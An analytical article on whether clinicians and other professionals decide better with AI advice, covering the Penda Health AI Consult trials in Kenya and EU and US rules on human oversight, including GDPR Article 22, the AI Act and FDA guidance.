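Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits. (Their two groups, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, add up to 39,579, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

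A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, which began in March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Per 100 visits | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
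| Errors in taking the history | 28 | 19 | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Errors in choosing tests | 35 | 31 | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Errors in diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Errors in treatment | 57 | 49 | 13% (7% to 18%) |

*Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.*

The physician panel judged that more than half of the visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 4.3% of patients seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the errors the physicians counted evidently did not stop patients from feeling better within about a week.

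Pairs of physician raters also agreed only a little more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22) on whether a visit contained a treatment error. Since the raters did not know who had the tool, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

A bigger concern is that the raters judged written records, and AI Consult changes how clinicians write. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a note doesn't mention whether a child has a stiff neck, a rater can't tell whether the clinician failed to check or checked and didn't write it down. This problem could affect the 32% fall in history-taking errors most, because the tool prompts clinicians for missing details and the raters mark them down for omitting them.

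Coaching seems to have made a large difference. In February, before coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians left a serious concern unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then gave clinicians personal feedback and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved concerns fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others. Penda had also been making the tool faster and refining its instructions, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

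OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physician panel and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and another ten at Penda. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised on the tool's further development. Random assignment and raters who didn't know the group assignments protect against much of the possible bias, but not against the choice of a measure that suits the product, so an independent trial with a patient outcome is especially useful.

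### The 2026 randomised trial

Such a trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool, but had no role in the trial.

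The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted as failures.

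Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes no effect. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. All three results were statistically significant.

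Measures of specific actions changed much less. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, unnecessary malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they can't rule out a useful change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the language model. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

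### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that randomly assigning clinicians left the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw a clinician without it and 1,088 saw one with it.

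This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for example because their patients are sicker. The table uses invented numbers for two clinics to show how.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

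Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because a larger share of the AI group came from the clinic where treatment often fails. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjustment removes most of the distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so that one busy clinician with many failures doesn't determine the result.

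The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This result is less consistent than it sounds, because the method pulls each clinic's figure towards the overall average, so the estimate for a clinic with few failures mostly reflects the overall result. A table of failures for each clinic and group would let readers check the reversal.

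News coverage could easily have given readers different impressions of the result. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both add that the difference was not statistically significant.

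### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases, or 28%.

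The 23% of alerts that clinicians did not follow at all account for only part of the problem. Even if the reviewers had objected to all 232 of those responses, 484 other responses would still be unjustified. The advice was good enough that the reviewers probably accepted full compliance, and if so, clinicians partly followed the advice in all 484 cases. For example, a clinician might add a missing diagnosis to the record but leave the prescription unchanged. A hospital that counted only ignored alerts would miss most of the unjustified responses.

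The reviewers were not present at the visits, however, and some of the clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections as a problem even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Researchers would have to interview clinicians soon after the visits to find out how many of the 716 responses had a good reason behind them.

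### Why better ratings may not have reached patients

Patients may have benefited even though the trial was too small to show it. Its designers optimistically planned for treatment failure to halve, from 2% to 1%. By a rough calculation using their other assumptions, a trial would need 40,000 to 50,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000. That number fits a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths, which affected only 31 patients in this one.

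Many of the patients also had little to gain within two weeks. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many common infections clear up without treatment. Conditions such as high blood pressure do their damage over years. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. If Njeri had missed the defect, the boy's cold would probably still have cleared up, and the trial might well have recorded a success.

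Treatment failure also depends partly on what patients choose to do. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because they felt someone had taken them seriously. Patients who follow a clinician's good advice to come back if they don't improve would also count as failures. The tool could therefore improve care in ways that raise the measured failure rate.

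Clinicians may not have acted on the advice enough for it to help. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the best results of the 2025 study came during a period of intensive coaching. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult until a few days before the trial. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

Low uptake resembles the underreliance in the advice experiments described earlier, and how the advice is presented can change it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it and 34% of the time when it did not. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it did not. About 92% of red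 alerts are sound, so more trust in them would probably help on balance.

One patient died in each group of the study by Korom and colleagues, and the tool had raised red alerts in both cases. Nobody could see the alerts in the control group, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them in the other group. Korom and colleagues think that acting on the alerts might have saved lives. The two cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the tool's first response was red at some point in 35% to 50% of all visits. A red alert before a death is therefore not surprising, even if the alert was right.

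One possible explanation is that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes more than patients' care. It lets clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into the notes, so reviewers may sometimes be grading text the model wrote.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether help from a language model improved care at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from the model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined and treated the same patients and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement.

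The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so ignored advice can't explain that result. Laboratory tests support the same conclusion. With the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative and more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but they did not find significantly more illness. The on-site physicians could be wrong too, especially if they share local habits that the model correctly flagged. Still, this is the best evidence that ratings based on notes can overstate an improvement in care.

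Finally, the trial's model, GPT-4o, was well behind the best models by the time the results appeared, and Penda had chosen it partly for its speed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The red alerts partly support this, since a better model could not improve much on them when 92% of their advice was already sound. But the review behind that figure covered only the alerts the tool raised, and the 2025 safety reports include three cases in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course, one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

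### How much a better model could add

An example with invented numbers shows how these explanations interact. Suppose treatment would fail for 20 of 1,000 patients, and better decisions could prevent 10 of those failures. The tool correctly alerts clinicians to 6 of the 10, and they act properly on a third of those alerts.

| | Correct alerts for preventable failures | Share acted on | Failures prevented per 1,000 |
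|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 6 | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| Better model | 9 | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| Current model, all correct alerts acted on | 6 | all | 6 |
| Better model, all correct alerts acted on | 9 | all | 9 |

With these numbers, a much better model prevents one more failure, while better use of the current one prevents four more. The better model's added benefit triples once clinicians act on its alerts. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 20 failures to 18. If clinicians already acted on most good alerts and the tool missed most problems, improving the model would help more.

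### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, so researchers could test them against each other.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are too rare | Repeat the trial with about five times as many patients | Fewer failures with AI |
| Illness is mild or follow-up too short | Follow patients with serious or long-term conditions for a year | A benefit mainly in these patients |
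| Clinicians don't act on the advice | Randomly assign some clinicians with the tool to coaching | Fewer failures with coaching |
| Ratings reward good notes | Have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients | Better ratings for notes but not for care |
| The model is too old | Randomly assign clinicians to the old or a newer model | Fewer failures with the newer model |

The second examination is probably the most valuable, because it needs hundreds or thousands of patients rather than tens of thousands. It would also show what the clinician missed and never recorded, which neither AI Consult nor a reviewer of the notes can detect.

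A larger trial could also learn more from each patient by running the tool silently in the control group, as Penda did in 2025. Researchers could then compare only the visits in which the tool raised, or would have raised, a red alert. If the tool works mainly through these alerts, including other visits dilutes the measured effect. The comparison should use alerts based on information from the start of the visit, such as the patient's temperature and heart rate, because clinicians who have learned from the tool trigger fewer alerts later in the visit.

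Some of the research needs no new patients. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the model's advice and the outcomes for the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. A researcher could run a current model on the same notes and ask physicians to judge its alerts alongside the original ones. That would show how many problems GPT-4o missed, though not whether clinicians would have acted on the new alerts.

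## What European and US law requires when a person decides with AI

The Kenyan clinicians decided every patient's treatment themselves, using the language model for advice. European and US law give great weight to whether a person makes the final decision, as the clinicians did. Some legal protections apply only when no person really makes the decision. Other rules require that a person be able to understand and overrule the AI's output. Very few rules require evidence that the person then decides well.

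### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

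The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument. It scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

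In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role", even if a bank then decides whether to lend. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Without this rule, people could be left without an explanation of their score, because the agency that produced it could withhold its method on the ground that it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know the method.

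Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if it has one of the three permitted grounds and provides the safeguards. The German court doubted that its national law supplied a valid ground, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

### A bank that nearly always follows the score

Suppose a bank's loan officers see an outside agency's score for every applicant and refuse 97 of every 100 people with low scores. Although an officer signs each refusal, the score itself probably counts as the decision under the judgment. The agency would then need a legal justification for the score and would have to explain it to applicants. The bank may be free to decide for itself about people with high scores, because the German court's finding concerned only low ones.

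Dane County's judges would be a clear case on the other side if EU law applied to them, because those who saw the risk score imposed cash bail in only about half of the cases where the formula recommended it.

The cases in between are harder. A commentary on Mondaq notes that it is unclear what "draw strongly" on a score means in practice for a lender. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If so, the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as advice at another.

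Counting refusals can't fully settle that fact. The table shows two invented banks that treat low scorers identically.

| Refusals per 100 low-scoring applicants | Officers see the score | Officers don't see the score |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 97 | 60 |
| Second bank | 97 | 95 |

At the first bank, the score changes the result for at least 37 applicants. At the second, officers reach nearly the same result from payslips and bank statements, so the score has little effect. A bank could find out which of the two it resembles by withholding the score from a random sample of files, as Dane County did with its hearings. The judgment did not have to address how to prove reliance, because the German court had already made a finding on it.

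The rule also gives banks an odd incentive to tell officers to approve more low scorers, regardless of whether those applicants repay, because Article 22 is then less likely to apply. Meehl's studies suggest that such departures from a formula often make decisions less accurate. Article 22 limits how far a decision may depend on a machine, whether or not that improves accuracy.

A bank that computes its own score can explain its method, so the gap that worried the CJEU is smaller. But if its officers approve whatever the model produces, their approval seems to add little.

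### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

A person's genuine involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas the EU AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as *high-risk*. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in some products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

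The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) to mean that having a person in charge does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Some Annex III systems can be exempt on other grounds, but not if they profile people, as a credit score does. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

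According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, detect problems and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

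Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Among the ways this can go wrong, the compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* includes requiring a superior's approval for an override. Allegheny County's hotline has such a rule for its highest-scoring families.

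Article 14 also sets part of the aggregation rule for one use, the remote identification of people from their face or another physical feature. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is stricter than the hybrid confirmation tree, where a second person judges only disputed cases. Both people know the AI's result, however, so this is not independent aggregation.

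None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
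| Systems on the market or in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for older systems, a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without new duties. This gives providers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a newer one would be more accurate.

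The bank that refuses 97 of 100 low scorers could meet all of these duties once they apply. Its officers might understand the score, know about automation bias and have full authority to approve a low scorer's loan, yet rarely do so. Article 14 doesn't set a standard for how often overseers should catch the system's errors.

Article 14 also mentions only overreliance on AI advice, not underreliance. In the data behind the hybrid confirmation tree, underreliance was more common. A provider that responded by making users more suspicious of the AI could make their decisions worse.

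### The US test for clinical software

American law draws its line in a different place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps clinicians decide. A 2016 law excludes software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
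3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a criterion remains a device. It is not banned, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Mammography and chest X-ray software fails the first criterion however the radiologist uses it.

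The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from a patient's record. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how they built it and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data.

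Two of the agency's examples show how the test works. One program, which passes, lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match them. Another uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to list follow-up options after a mammogram report. It fails because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, describe the training and validation data in enough detail, or show which variables influenced the recommendation.

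The FDA also considers urgency, because it thinks clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm like the one in the first section also counts as a device.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion, and the 2026 guidance moved it to the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds that this leaves the overall approach unchanged. Covington also notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is "time critical". The 2026 guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate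 and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

The SCHUFA judgment depended on how lenders used the score, whereas the FDA's test depends on what the developer intends and discloses. Software could therefore pass the FDA's test even if a physician accepted every recommendation without reading it. The guidance says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases.

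Giving clinicians the basis for a recommendation to review can even increase overreliance. In an experiment described in the previous section, physicians were much less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a citation. The fourth criterion requires far more than a citation, and good validation data could help a physician judge when to trust a tool. But a developer would have to test whether physicians use such information well.

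### Green's objection, and what oversight is for

Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that most people cannot do what such policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives false assurance. Agencies can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

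Much of the evidence in the earlier sections supports the first objection, especially where the person and the AI study the same material. The objection is weaker where the person knows more than the AI. For example, Allegheny County's hotline staff, who had the call and the records, often made up for scores that were wrongly low. A policy that requires "human oversight" without specifying what the overseer will know does not distinguish between these situations.

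A person can catch errors, but is also needed to answer for the decision and to hear appeals from people who are refused a loan or lose a job. The safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR serve this purpose by letting people give their view and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions.

An appeal also puts the reviewer in a better position than an officer checking a stream of scores. Suppose an applicant shows that a debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name. The reviewer now has information that the model didn't have and that bears directly on the score, so he or she doesn't need to be good at detecting the model's errors in general.

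This is a good reason to keep human review, but it doesn't fully answer Green. Appeals reveal only some errors, because people who wrongly receive a loan won't complain, and many who are wrongly refused won't either. Reviewers also need the authority and time to change the result. It is unfair to hold an officer accountable for a mistake they had no realistic way of noticing.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency adopted the algorithm. This would keep the right to appeal but remove the assumption that having a person in the process is itself a safeguard.

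### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received borrowed money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

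About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

| Arrangement | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
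| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI, so the warning did not make them rely less on the discriminatory one. This is a useful test of Article 14's emphasis on awareness, although the warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias.

The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with the AI than without it, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

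It may seem strange that people could largely ignore an AI and still adopt its bias. An invented example shows how. Without AI, professionals choosing between 100 similar pairs of one man and one woman pick the woman 52 times. The AI recommends the man in 90 pairs, and each recommendation raises the chance of choosing the recommended person by five percentage points. The professionals now pick the woman 48 times:

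90 × 0.47 + 10 × 0.57 = 48

They agree with the AI in only about 53 of the 100 pairs, yet a slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men. An auditor who looked only at how often people overruled the AI would conclude that they were using plenty of independent judgement.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, and its results support this well. Its suggestion that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination is less certain, because no group left the decision to the AI. The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred. This claim needs some care, because their preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

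The experiment also put the overseers at a disadvantage. They saw only a short table of facts that the AI had also used, received no feedback, and had no instructions on when to overrule it. In later interviews, participants asked for such instructions and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They also thought their main contribution was to judge an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. The results therefore apply best to an officer who checks scores on a screen, and less well to one who has met the applicant.

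### Which rules require evidence about the final decisions

Article 22, Article 14 and the FDA's fourth criterion do not require testing whether people make better decisions with the AI. Evidence about actual decisions can determine whether Article 22 applies, as it did in SCHUFA, but that evidence is about how often lenders follow the score, not how often they are right. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but this duty covers the system's own performance and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems.

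A US medical device regulation from 2020 covers software that marks suspicious areas on images such as mammograms. The manufacturer must provide test results showing that the software improves the performance of the people reading the images, although the tests don't always have to include a study with such readers. These results are evidence about the accuracy of decisions, but not the kind of evidence about patients that the trials in Sweden and Kenya collected.

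The EU could add something similar without rewriting the Act. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It is also to issue guidelines on the oversight duties. In the template, the Commission could ask providers to collect from deployers the AI's recommendation, the person's final decision and what happened afterwards. In the workshops that followed the Joint Research Centre's experiment, experts and policymakers wanted regulators to assess real outcomes rather than mere compliance with rules.

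A bank would find this harder than a hospital, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could still learn something by showing officers the score in a random half of cases, then comparing approvals and defaults between the two halves. If officers approved more loans with the score and no more borrowers defaulted, the bank would have evidence that the score improves their decisions.
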